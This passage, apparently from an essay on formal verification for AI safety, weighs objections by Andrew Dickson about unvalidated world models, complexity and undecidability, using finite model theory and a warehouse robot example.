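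Critics object that nobody can validate the world model. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs can at best concern rough approximations of the physical world. Finite model theory can't settle this dispute, because its theorems are about mathematical structures and don't address whether a structure matches the physical world.

The model needn't be accurate in every detail, since an over-approximation is enough to prove requirements that every run must meet. If nobody can predict where people will walk, the model can let them walk anywhere. This weakens the objection but doesn't answer it, since a shelf may still collapse in a way that the model excludes. Only evidence about real shelves can show how likely that is. A very permissive model may also contain so many dangerous runs that no useful plan is provably safe.

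Dickson also argues that the most worrying threats are too complex to model. Finite model theory supports a narrower version of this objection. Checking a system described by rules is PSPACE-complete even for simple safety requirements, and for fleets of unlimited size no algorithm can compute a cut-off for every program. But a large domain isn't an obstacle by itself, as the loading bay with infinitely many serial numbers shows. The objection is strongest for a world model with many interacting objects whose differences matter.

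Two other objections have less support. The first is that formal languages are too weak to express safety. Fixed-point logic can express every property in P on ordered structures, so the difficulty is usually in deciding what counts as harm, not in finding a logic that can express the decision. The second is that undecidability makes guarantees impossible. A verifier can still give a guarantee by rejecting any plan it can't prove safe in time. It will reject some safe plans, and the robot may get less done, but it won't approve an unsafe plan as long as the model and the specification are right.

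The verifier avoids analysing networks only if the world model is not itself a neural network. If developers train a network to predict what will happen in the warehouse and use it as the world model, every proof about a plan is also a proof about that network, and the complexity results for networks apply again. A network can still help write the world model, as long as its output is a set of rules in a language for which verification is feasible.
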